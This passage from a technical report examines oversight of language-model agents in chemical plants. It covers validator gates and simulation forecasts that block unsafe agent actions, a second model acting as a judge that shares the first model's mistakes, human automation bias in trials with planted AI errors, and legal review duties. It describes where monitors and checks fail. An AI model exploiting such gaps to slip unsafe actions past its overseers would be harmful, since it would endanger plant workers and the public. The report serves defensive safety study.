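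The failing version at T4 has the right diagnosis, good evidence and a permitted action, so only the simulation can reveal the problem. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) use a similar example, in which a temperature target is within its permitted range but the cooling is already at its maximum. They describe fixed checks as taking almost no time but being unable to predict how the plant will respond. Simulation is slower, so the model gets fewer attempts, and the software should show it exactly which limit its proposed action breached and by how much.

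*OperAItor* shows how T4 can work in practice. The software simulates the next 30 minutes with and without the proposed action, and calculates how close each measurement comes to its trip. For an upper limit, the formula is

margin = (limit − predicted value) / (limit − normal value)

The margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the trip. With the feed halved, the temperature peaks at 99 °C, so the smallest margin is (105 − 99) / (105 − 80) = 0.24. If nobody acts, the temperature reaches 105 °C after 30 minutes and the margin falls to 0. The software rejects an action that would cross a limit or make the smallest margin more than 0.2 lower than it would be with no action.

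A small feed cut that let the temperature reach 104 °C would also pass, with a margin of 0.04. T4 rejects actions that the simulation predicts will be harmful, but it doesn't ensure that an action is sufficient. The person who approves the proposal still has to consider whether a bigger cut would be better.

### Twenty faults and five ways of checking

*OperAItor* compared five ways of checking a model's actions in its simulated acetone plant:

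- **No validator:** the software carries out any command that the control system can execute.
- **Judge:** a second call to the same language model reviews the proposal against written criteria.
- **Digital twin:** a copy of the simulated plant predicts the next 30 minutes.
- **Fixed checks:** the proposal goes through ADMIT gates T0 to T3.
- **Fixed checks and forecast:** the proposal goes through T0 to T4.

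The model could make up to four proposals per decision. If the judge or an ADMIT gate rejected them all, the software did nothing. The digital twin could instead choose the least bad proposal, provided the forecast for that proposal was better than the forecast for doing nothing.

Without an agent, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. The table gives the number of stops with each model and, in brackets, the average time per decision.

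| Model | No validator | Judge | Digital twin | Fixed checks | Fixed checks and forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, frequent decisions | 9 (21 s) | 11 (29 s) | 5 (167 s) | 5 (42 s) | 6 (143 s) |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 (8 s) | 6 (20 s) | 7 (118 s) | 5 (28 s) | 7 (99 s) |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 (66 s) | 7 (96 s) | 7 (336 s) | 8 (219 s) | 7 (398 s) |
| Mistral 7B | 7 (76 s) | 7 (66 s) | 7 (405 s) | 7 (196 s) | 7 (361 s) |
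| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 (138 s) | 15 (164 s) | 12 (109 s) | 7 (90 s) | 9 (191 s) |

In the first row, GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other rows, the model made one decision per fault and another only if a serious new alarm sounded or another pump failed.

For Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, the checks made almost no difference. Both models cut the stops from 18 to 7 without a validator. Many of the faults were pump failures, and the remedy was to start the spare pump. Four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling and three with a leaking drum were hard for almost every set-up, which probably explains why the number 7 appears so often in the table.

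The checks seemed to help GPT-5 nano more when it made frequent decisions, since more decisions give a model more chances to do harm. The digital twin and the fixed checks each reduced its stops from 9 to 5. In one scenario, a vent valve gradually lost capacity. With no validator, GPT-5 nano repeatedly cut production and changed the pressure target. The plant got through the vent fault, but these changes upset the balance of flows. After the fault was gone, a drum ran low and the plant stopped at about 237 minutes. An action chosen with the digital twin kept the plant running.

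Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, improved the most, with the fixed checks reducing its stops from 13 to 7. Most of this improvement probably came from four scenarios with a single failed pump, where Llama did nothing without a validator but started the spare pump within two and a half minutes with the fixed checks. The gates blocking bad actions was therefore probably not the main reason for the improvement. Filling in a structured record, or receiving specific reasons for a rejection, may have prompted the model to act. The ADMIT set-ups also used a language model to plan the response, which could have helped.

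Adding the forecast to the fixed checks never reduced the number of stops by more than one, and with GPT-5 nano and Llama it increased the number. A stricter validator can reject useful actions as well as harmful ones. But each combination of model, check and scenario ran only once, so differences of one or two stops could easily be due to chance.

The simulated safety system triggered most of the stops in this benchmark, as designed, and no model could override it. The results therefore show how well each set-up avoided expensive shutdowns, but provide little evidence of how well it would prevent accidents.

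The simulation also paused while the models and validators worked. One failed pump stopped the plant about 7 minutes after the fault began, and Qwen3 8B with fixed checks and a forecast took an average of 6.6 minutes per decision. Detecting the fault also takes time, so the model's answer could have come too late in a real plant. A faster computer would help, but a plant should still test its validator in a simulation that keeps running while the validator works.

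### A second language model as the judge

A language-model judge is easy to add because it needs no simulation or plant profile. In *OperAItor*, the judge had to check whether a proposed action addressed the suspected fault, moved the controls in the right direction, stayed away from trip limits and was proportionate. It approved some actions that led to stops and rejected others that might have helped. With a judge, stops rose from 13 to 15 for Llama and from 9 to 11 for GPT-5 nano when the model made frequent decisions. In the other three comparisons, the judge made little or no difference.

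A judge is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the model it judges. Suppose 20% of a model's proposals are wrong. If the judge misses a fifth of these, 4% of all proposals are wrong and approved. If it misses three-fifths because it shares most of the model's misconceptions, 12% are.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this kind of overlap on general test questions. Models acting as judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves, and they overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews other evidence that judges favour their own model family, although some of the apparent favouritism may reflect better answers.

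Using a judge model from another provider should help, but it won't remove the errors that most models share. A plant can measure how often the judge is wrong by testing it on proposals that engineers have already marked as right or wrong. The plant should repeat the test whenever it changes the judge or the model being judged.

### Mistakes that pass every check

A false entry in the plant profile can make every later check give the wrong answer. If the profile gives the resin mixture's decomposition temperature as 190 °C instead of 140 °C, a proposal to run at 130 °C could have a complete record, accurate readings and a large predicted margin, even though the mixture would be only 10 °C from decomposition. *ADMITBench* warns that incomplete procedures and incorrect safety limits can produce misleading verdicts, and it asks engineers to review the profile and record the source of every rule.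 Vyas and colleagues also say that people must still review safety-critical information that software extracts from engineering documents.

The fixed gates also let some unacceptable proposals through when the profile is correct. In a separate test, *OperAItor* put 20 deliberately unacceptable proposals through the ADMIT checks, which blocked 12. Four of the blocked proposals involved bypassing a safety function, six lacked the required evidence, and two skipped steps in a procedure.

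A digital twin can share the error it is supposed to catch. If engineers build the twin from a heat of reaction that a language model has halved, the twin will make the dangerous 30 °C process look harmless. The twin in *OperAItor* had no such errors, because it was an exact copy of the simulated plant and started from the plant's true state, including the active faults. A real twin starts from instrument readings, so a drifting thermometer would give both the twin and the model wrong temperatures. To catch these errors, engineers need to compare the twin with laboratory tests and measurements that they did not use to build it.

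Slow effects can fall outside the forecast. Suppose a drum normally holds 30 units of liquid, the plant stops when the level falls to 10.6, and a proposed action would drain 0.1 units a minute. After 30 minutes the drum still holds 27 units. Its margin has fallen from 1 to about 0.85, which is within the allowed drop of 0.2, so the action passes T4. If nothing else changes, the plant stops after a little over three hours. A longer forecast would catch this, but Alhazmi's six-hour forecasts still missed actions that together drained a vessel over 16.5 hours. Vyas and colleagues recommend that software keep comparing the plant with the forecast after a slow action begins. An operator could then see the level falling and reverse the change in time.

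Some faults have no good remedy among the permitted actions. For the four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, *OperAItor* simulated individual actions, including starting spare pumps, cutting production and opening emergency cooling. None kept the plant within its safe limits throughout the forecast. A combination of actions might have worked, but that analysis did not test any. In such a case, a validator can reject every bad proposal and still leave the plant heading for a trip, so it needs a deadline as well as rules. In *From Detection to Action*, the software hands control to the safety system if no acceptable plan emerges in time.

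## How well people catch a model's errors

The person who approves a proposal can still catch an error that every automatic check missed. But reviewers miss errors too, and seeing the model's answer first can make some errors harder to spot. The best recent experiments come from medicine, where doctors, like process engineers, have to judge plausible advice on incomplete evidence.

### Why reviewers miss errors

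Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and search less for evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this bias leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system doesn't flag. In a control room, an operator might cut the wrong feed because the assistant recommended it, or miss a stopped stirrer because the assistant didn't mention it.

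The same report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. HAZOP software that lets reviewers accept a row with one click but requires a written reason to reject it would therefore discourage them from correcting errors.

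People also defer more when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Engineers may therefore do the least checking on the answers that most need it. For example, an engineer can check a relief valve's set pressure against its data sheet in a minute, but checking a decomposition temperature may take a laboratory test.

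A related problem is anchoring, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974. People stay too close to the first number or idea they see. Suppose an engineer would have guessed 140 °C for the resin mixture, but first reads the model's figure of 190 °C. The engineer might settle on 170 °C and consider that cautious because it is 20 degrees lower. Lists can have the same effect. After reading a draft that lists pump and valve faults as causes, a reviewer may think of more pump and valve faults but overlook the stirrer.

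Time pressure leaves less opportunity to look for contrary evidence. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) put 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the hardest scenario, they had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during an alarm flood. Filtering out non-critical alarms significantly reduced errors in that scenario but not in the two calmer ones. The experiment is good evidence that overload causes mistakes. However, it compared kinds of support, including an AI assistant, rather than right and wrong advice, so it doesn't measure how many wrong suggestions an operator would catch.

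Some reviewers may also worry about the consequences of disagreeing with a model. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports interviews with nine emergency physicians about an AI display for trauma care. The physicians wanted to be free to ignore its advice, but some worried about their legal position if the patient's record showed that they had ignored it. A plant operator who overrides a logged recommendation and turns out to be wrong could face similar questions.

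### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

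Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered unadjusted scores on the other three by about 23 points.

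The training didn't fully protect the physicians from bad AI advice. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so we can't tell whether bad advice was worse than no advice.

Many plants will want an assistant that cites its sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested one called CORA in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. CORA searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

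CORA raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 wrong answers becoming right and 23 right answers becoming wrong. The risk was concentrated in cases where the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

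These numbers are small, and the 95% interval for the lower rate runs from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign the citation support at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the source more generously, so something other than the citation may have changed the physician's mind.

Even so, the result is a serious warning for retrieval systems. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians saw support for its answer in the citations, and on 65.8% of the others, so citations were a useful signal most of the time. A reviewer who learns that cited answers are usually right has good reason to check them less, which makes it easier to approve a temperature from a real test report on the wrong mixture.

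Experience helps people catch a model's errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
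|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group did badly after only ten good suggestions. A plant assistant might be right for months before its first serious mistake.

A trial with pathologists had a much better result. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. One possible reason is that pathologists examine the tissue themselves and can check the prediction against it. An engineer who has only the model's summary of a calorimetry report can't check it against the original data.

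### How far this applies to engineers and operators

Expertise and a personal stake in the outcome may reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four others. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The few of the nine that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no evidence of bias also used experts on suitable tasks.

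Even so, engineers reviewing their own plant might miss a model's errors. The physicians in Pakistan and in Chanda's experiment were also experts doing familiar work, and wrong advice misled many of them. But they worked on written exercises with no patient at risk, so they may have been less careful than an engineer who signs a real hazard study.

The results apply most directly to an engineer at a desk who asks an assistant for a fact and checks its source, because CORA's users did almost the same thing. They apply less well to HAZOP reviews. Members of a HAZOP team can challenge each other, but they may face 200 rows instead of 16 questions, and they must also notice what the draft leaves out. The medical experiments tested whether doctors would reject a wrong answer they were shown, which is easier than noticing a missing row.

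Control rooms differ the most from written medical cases, because the plant keeps changing while the operator thinks. The experiment in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* suits them better. Its 35 trauma providers listened to cases lasting about 90 seconds, with a countdown clock running, and had 30 more seconds to decide on treatment. Three of the 12 recommendations each provider saw were deliberately wrong. A similar experiment with experienced operators and a simulated reactor would be more useful to a plant than another set of written medical cases.

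Adding a human reviewer doesn't guarantee better results than the AI alone. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies reached a similar conclusion. Kim found much the same when language models, rather than people, received advice from a specialist diagnostic program.

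Part of the reason is that people also reject good advice. Medical Economics calls this algorithm aversion and reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject have found it, most strongly among highly trained experts. In Chanda's experiment, physicians failed to adopt the correct answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they were wrong and CORA was right. Simply warning engineers to distrust the model could therefore lead them to accept fewer of its errors but reject more of its correct advice.

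### Who should go first

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, an independent researcher in Ottawa, offers a mathematical model of how the order of work affects a safety analysis. The "shadow" in the title is the narrowing of an engineer's thinking after reading an AI's draft. Siddique compares four arrangements:

- **AI drafts first:** a person reviews and adds to the AI's analysis.
- **Independent work:** three analysts and the AI make separate lists, which a lead analyst merges.
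- **Clerical help:** people do all the safety reasoning, and the AI formats documents and checks references to standards.
- **Human goes first:** an analyst finishes a list, then asks the AI what is missing.

Quality here is the share of real hazards that appear in the final analysis. Siddique assumes that a person working alone finds 85% of them (h = 0.85) and that the AI finds 65% (a = 0.65). The last column applies the same formulas to an AI that finds 95%.

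| Arrangement | Formula | AI finds 65% | AI finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts first | a + (1 − a) × s × h | 68% | 95.4% |
| Independent work | 1 − r × b − (1 − r) × (1 − h)³ × (1 − a) | 88% | 88.0% |
| Clerical help | h × (1 − e × d) | 84% | 83.7% |
| Human goes first | h + (1 − h) × c × (1 − v) × a | 90% | 92.0% |

The low score for AI-first drafting comes from s, the share of their normal ability that reviewers keep for finding hazards the AI missed. Siddique multiplies four factors to get it:

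s = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10

The framing of the AI's draft hides 20% of the possibilities from reviewers (0.8). Reviewers spend 70% of their effort checking the draft and 30% exploring beyond it (0.3). They keep only 70% of the findings that the AI didn't make (0.7), and managers cut their time by 40% because the draft arrived quickly (0.6). As a result, reviewers find only about 9% of the hazards that the AI missed, which adds 3 percentage points to the AI's 65%.

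When the participants work independently, the correlation between them is r = 0.3 and the probability of a shared blind spot is b = 0.4. When the AI gives clerical help, there is a 3% chance that the work unintentionally includes some safety reasoning (e = 0.03), which would affect half of the issues (d = 0.5). When the human goes first, the analyst accepts 70% of the AI's additions (c = 0.7), and seeing the analyst's list reduces the AI's ability to find new hazards by 30% (v = 0.3).

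Siddique says that the values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. A plant therefore can't use the percentages to predict how many hazards it will find. The formulas are still worth testing because they show which assumptions produce the ranking.

### Testing Siddique's model

An AI has to be better than Siddique reports before AI-first drafting matches a person working alone. According to the formula, the break-even point is

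a = h × (1 − s) / (1 − s × h) ≈ 0.84

Siddique gives 0.74, but an AI that found 74% of the hazards would bring the total to only 76%, short of 85%. Under Siddique's assumptions, the AI should write the first draft only if it is nearly as good as the person at finding hazards.

Under the formulas, raising the AI's ability to 95% moves AI-first drafting from last place to first. Whether a tool helps therefore depends on both its capability and its use, contrary to Siddique's argument that it depends "entirely on how it is used, not how capable it is". A plant can't choose an arrangement without estimating how many hazards its model finds.

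The same test shows a mistake in the formula for independent work. The merged list includes everything the AI found, so if the AI finds 95% of the hazards, the merged list must contain at least 95%. The formula gives at most 88%, because its shared-blind-spot term, r × b, removes 12% however good the participants are. Siddique includes this term only for independent work, although a person and an AI can share a blind spot in any arrangement.

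The ranking of the top two arrangements depends on the blind-spot term and the number of people. With one analyst instead of three, independent work finds 84.3% of the hazards, slightly fewer than the person alone. If we also remove the blind-spot term, it finds 94.8%, more than the human-first arrangement.

Siddique writes that time pressure also affects independent work and the analyst's first list, but leaves it out of both formulas and uses the full 85%. Siddique estimates a 15% loss for independent work. If the same loss applied to the analyst who goes first, the figure for that arrangement would fall from 90% to 81%, so going first helps only if managers leave enough time for it.

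All the formulas in Siddique's model count only omissions. For AI-first drafting, Siddique assumes that the reviewer keeps every true entry and removes every false one. The medical experiments make this hard to believe. Lee and colleagues found that most of the HAZOP scenarios their models wrote were invalid. If 130 rows of a 200-row draft were false and the reviewers caught 90% of them, 13 false rows would remain, and any of them could list a safeguard that doesn't work. Siddique's model also counts the time spent checking rows only as a loss, although checking removes the false ones.

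I think Siddique's main practical point holds despite these problems. If an analyst finishes a list before seeing the AI's, the AI's list can't have anchored the analyst, and the plant keeps a record of what a person found unaided.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see a customised GPT-4's assessment either before or after making their own. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's assessment first, 82% when they saw it second, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The difference between the first two scores could easily be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9%.

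This doesn't refute Siddique, whose formulas also favour AI-first drafting when the AI is better than unaided people. The AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), higher than the unaided physicians. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order protects people better when the AI is wrong.

They also noticed that the AI can anchor on the physicians' answers. When physicians went first, they pasted their answers into the prompt along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. A HAZOP team that wants an independent list from the model should leave its own list out of the prompt until the model has finished.

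### Reviews that may never happen

In these experiments, someone always reviewed the advice. A survey of American workers suggests that many AI-written safety documents don't get an independent review. TRADESAFE, which sells lockout devices and other safety equipment, ran the survey in September 2026 and published it on 6 October, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures* (2026).

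Tilo (2026), in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*, gives the fullest account. The 514 respondents worked in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. Of the 399 who could see how their employer produced safety documents, 51% said it used generative AI to help write them. Only 49% of respondents said that somebody independently reviewed the AI's output before use, and the answers varied greatly by job:

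| Role | Reported independent review |
|---|---|
| Company leaders | 74% |
| Supervisors and managers | 52% |
| Frontline workers | 36% |
| Safety professionals | 23% |

The low figure for safety professionals is worrying because they are probably the people most likely to know whether a review took place. But EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) describes the other 77% as not reporting a review, and that group could include people who didn't know whether there was one. Respondents also worked for different companies, so differences between workplaces may explain part of the gap between leaders and safety staff.

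Thirty-six percent of workers said they had seen an AI-generated safety document with an error, such as an outdated requirement or a missing hazard step. One in five reported an adverse outcome linked to such an error. Near misses were the most common, at 11%, and 3% reported a serious injury.

These figures don't give an injury rate, because several workers may have described the same event and nobody investigated whether the document caused it. TRADESAFE also sells safety products, and its sample wasn't specific to chemical plants. The survey is better evidence that responsibility is unclear, since only 18% of workers said their employer had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety content.

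According to SafetyNow's *When AI Writes The Safety Policy, Who Owns The Mistake?*, the US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab in April 2026. The agency found that the company had used AI to create drug specifications, procedures and production records and had failed to check them for accuracy and compliance.

### High ratings and missed errors

Companies often ask users what they think of an AI tool, which is much easier than measuring how many of its errors they catch. Iyenghar's machinery-safety study illustrates the difference. In the study, which covered motorised gates, autonomous transport vehicles, weaving machines and printing presses, an expert corrected ChatGPT's drafts until they matched the reference analyses. Average ratings out of 5 were 4.7 for accuracy, 4.8 for usability and 4.95 for time efficiency.

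Those ratings are good evidence that the process was pleasant and seemed fast. They don't measure how well reviewers catch errors, because measuring that requires a known set of errors and a count of how many the reviewer misses. An engineer reviewing a new plant also has no reference analysis to show when the corrections are complete.

The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial were just as enthusiastic. At least 95% of each group enjoyed working with the AI, found the collaboration valuable and said they would use it in their daily work. The trial included no planted errors, so these ratings don't show how well the physicians could catch mistakes.

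Many safety staff also trust AI. The Safety Mag's *AI wins safety leaders' trust as returns lag behind adoption* reports a survey by the software company VelocityEHS in which 70% of 1,008 professionals said they trusted AI-generated insights to inform their safety decisions. But in the experiment with 2,784 people, those with more favourable attitudes towards AI were less likely to correct its errors, so a tool that people like may need more checking.

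### Losing the skill to review

Reviewing a hazard study takes much the same knowledge as writing one, and engineers may lose that knowledge if a model does most of the writing. Medical Economics reports similar skill loss among endoscopists who used AI to help with colonoscopies. In *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026), the safety consultant Galloway argues that AI could help companies prevent accidents while weakening people's ability to recover when prevention fails. This is an opinion, but Amazu and colleagues describe a similar problem in automated plants, where operators must suddenly take over when the automation fails, after long periods of only monitoring.

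Junior engineers could be affected the most. An engineer who has sat through 20 HAZOPs has heard colleagues argue about causes such as stopped stirrers and stuck valves, while one who has only corrected finished worksheets may recognise those causes on the page but not think of them unprompted.

A plant that always lets the AI draft first might not notice a decline in its engineers' skill. Suppose the share of hazards that an engineer finds alone falls from 85% to 70%. By Siddique's formulas, the human-first arrangement would drop from 90% to about 80%, but AI-first drafting only from 68% to 67%, because the reviewer was already adding little. The worksheets would look the same, and the loss would become obvious only when the model was unavailable or wrong. Having engineers complete some studies without the model would give them practice and show the plant how much they can still find.

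## Which decisions the law and standards already reserve for people

Process-safety law, most of which was written long before language models existed, already requires people to do several of the reviews that a company might be tempted to leave to a model. A company that breaks a regulation can face fines or closure. A technical standard is binding only if a law, permit or contract adopts it, and official guidance is usually just advice. The binding rules tend to specify who must do a review much more clearly than how good the review has to be.

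### Hazard studies, procedures and changes in the United States

The main American rule is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) process safety management standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, which is a binding regulation even though it is called a standard. It applies to processes with at least a set quantity of a listed chemical, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine, and to most processes with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid. The table summarises eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* as it stood in August 2026.

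| Task | Who must do it | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis, such as a HAZOP | A team with expertise in engineering and operations, including an employee who knows the process and a member who knows the method | How much time the team spends, and how much of the analysis it writes itself |
| Update of the hazard analysis, at least every five years | A team that meets the same conditions | Whether the team starts afresh or edits the old study |
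| Yearly certification that operating procedures are current and accurate | The employer | Who checks the procedures, and how |
| Emergency shutdown | Qualified operators, to whom the procedures must assign responsibility | What advice the operators may use |
| Authorisation of changes | Whoever the employer's own written procedure names | The approver's qualifications |
| Safety review before start-up | The employer | The reviewers' number, qualifications and independence |
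| Compliance audit, at least every three years | At least one person who knows the process | The auditor's independence |

A company that accepted a model's HAZOP without assembling a team would break this rule. It is less clear whether a company would break it if a model wrote 200 rows and a qualified team read them in an afternoon. The rule requires the team to "perform" the analysis, and an inspector could argue that skimming a draft doesn't count. But the rule sets no minimum time or standard of thoroughness, and OSHA's non-mandatory advice allows teams as small as two people.

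The yearly certification of procedures is the clearest case where someone must sign off but no specific check is required. Suppose a site has 2,000 procedures. An engineer who spends a full working year reviewing them has about an hour for each, while a manager who signs for them all in one day has about 15 seconds for each. Both could produce the same certificate. The employer is still responsible if a procedure is wrong, but operators may have followed it before the error is found.

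For each equipment inspection, OSHA's rule requires the employer to record the date, the inspector's name, the equipment, the test performed and the result. It doesn't require a similar record of who checked a paragraph in a procedure or a row in a HAZOP.

The largest gap comes before the hazard analysis, when the employer must compile written information on the process, including data on thermal stability and the safe upper and lower limits for temperature and pressure. The rule doesn't require a named person to approve each number or a laboratory to measure it. A fully qualified HAZOP team could therefore work from a wrong decomposition temperature that somebody had copied from a chatbot. OSHA's non-mandatory advice is to supplement safety data sheets with information on runaway reactions where relevant, but it doesn't explain how to check that information.

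Before making any change other than a like-for-like replacement, the employer must follow a procedure that addresses the technical basis, the effect on safety, the operating procedures, the duration and who has to authorise it. OSHA advises that the operations, maintenance and safety departments all approve complex changes, while one authorised person with a checklist may be enough for minor ones. Operators can adjust the plant within its established limits without this review, but they need it to go outside them. The same presumably applies when an operator follows a model's suggestion.

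Under OSHA's guidance, revisions to computer programs, alarms and interlocks also count as changes. A company could therefore reasonably treat a new version of the model behind a control-room assistant as a change that needs review, even if operators see the same screen.

The rule doesn't mention AI, but the employer is responsible for meeting it whatever tool wrote the documents. The Food and Drug Administration took the same approach under drug law when it warned Purolea about AI-written procedures that nobody had properly checked.

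### The EPA's rule and Seveso III

The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) risk management rule parallels the OSHA rule but is meant to protect people and the environment outside the plant. The relevant section, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Process hazard analysis*, also requires a qualified team to update the hazard analysis at least every five years, and the company to resolve the team's findings and document how it did so. The EPA accepts updates completed under the OSHA rule, so one study can satisfy both agencies.

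The EPA expanded its Risk Management Program rule in 2024 and proposed to reverse much of that expansion in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), describes 14 substantive issues, including changes that would bring the rule closer to OSHA's. In August 2026 the firm expected a final version later that year. Plants covered by both rules will need a hazard-analysis team whatever the EPA decides, because OSHA requires one.

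In the European Union, the Seveso III directive has applied since June 2015 to sites with large quantities of dangerous substances. Through each member state's law, it requires companies to have a policy for preventing major accidents and a way of managing safety that covers hazard identification, changes and the responsibilities of staff. The directive doesn't prescribe a HAZOP or list who must be on the team, so it is less specific than the OSHA rule on this point.

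Seveso III requires sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances to send a safety report to a public authority and name the organisations that helped write it. The authority must examine the report, give the company its conclusions, and prohibit operation if the safety measures are seriously deficient. This is a real check by people outside the company, but they can't remeasure every decomposition temperature.

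### Competence and independence for automatic shutdowns

IEC 61511 is the main international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. Its legal force varies by country. In the United States, the OSHA rule requires employers to document that equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", and OSHA has accepted the American version of IEC 61511 as an example of such practices.

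The standard has three requirements that bear directly on human review:

- **Competence:** everyone who works on the safety system, from hazard analysis to maintenance, must be competent for the task, and the company needs a procedure for managing that competence.
- **Verification:** people must check the results of each stage of the work against that stage's requirements. The plan for these checks has to state who does them and how independent they are.
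- **Functional safety assessment:** a team must judge whether the system provides the safety the plant needs. At least one senior, competent member must come from outside the project's design team, and an assessment must take place before the hazard is present.

These requirements go further than the OSHA rule because they cover the reviewer's independence. If a model drafts the trip logic for the resin reactor and a design engineer corrects it, that engineer can't also serve as the independent senior member. But independence doesn't help if the designer and the assessor rely on the same wrong number in the design basis.

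IEC 61511 also bars a company from claiming that a protection layer in an ordinary control system reduces risk by more than a factor of ten, unless the company designs that system to the standard. In the earlier estimate, a cooling failure got past the alarm and the trip once in 10,000 years. Even with this limit, adding an AI assistant as a third layer would improve the estimate to once in 100,000 years on paper. The company shouldn't claim this improvement if the assistant reads the same thermometer as the alarm or only advises the operator who responds to the alarm.

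Standards bodies have begun to address AI separately. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report that describes risks and available methods but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The simulated trip system in *OperAItor* is an example of the second use, and a model that drafts trip logic for engineers is an example of the third.

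A new series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, covers the same three uses. BSI, the British standards body, says the series includes the use of AI to verify safety functions. This matters because a company might otherwise use one model to write trip logic and another to check it, with no competent person in between. According to the ISO/IEC project record, the part with worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. A technical specification doesn't bind a company by itself, even after publication.

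### Whether the EU AI Act's oversight duty reaches a chemical plant

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. A related article requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But awareness of automation bias doesn't fully prevent it, as the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan showed.

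These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission describes two ways a system can be classed as high-risk, and most uses of language models in chemical plants probably don't fit either.

One route to high-risk status under the EU AI Act is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes critical infrastructure. The European Commission says this category covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical production isn't on the list. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls the category a narrow gateway because a system must meet several conditions at once. A chemical site that also supplies heat or electricity to a town might be covered for that part of its operations.

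An AI system can also be high-risk under product safety rules. This applies if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product must undergo third-party conformity assessment. Regulated products include pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, both of which are common in chemical plants. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give two examples of safety components that could easily be in a chemical plant. One predicts runaway pressure, the other monitors gas concentrations, and both trigger shutdowns.

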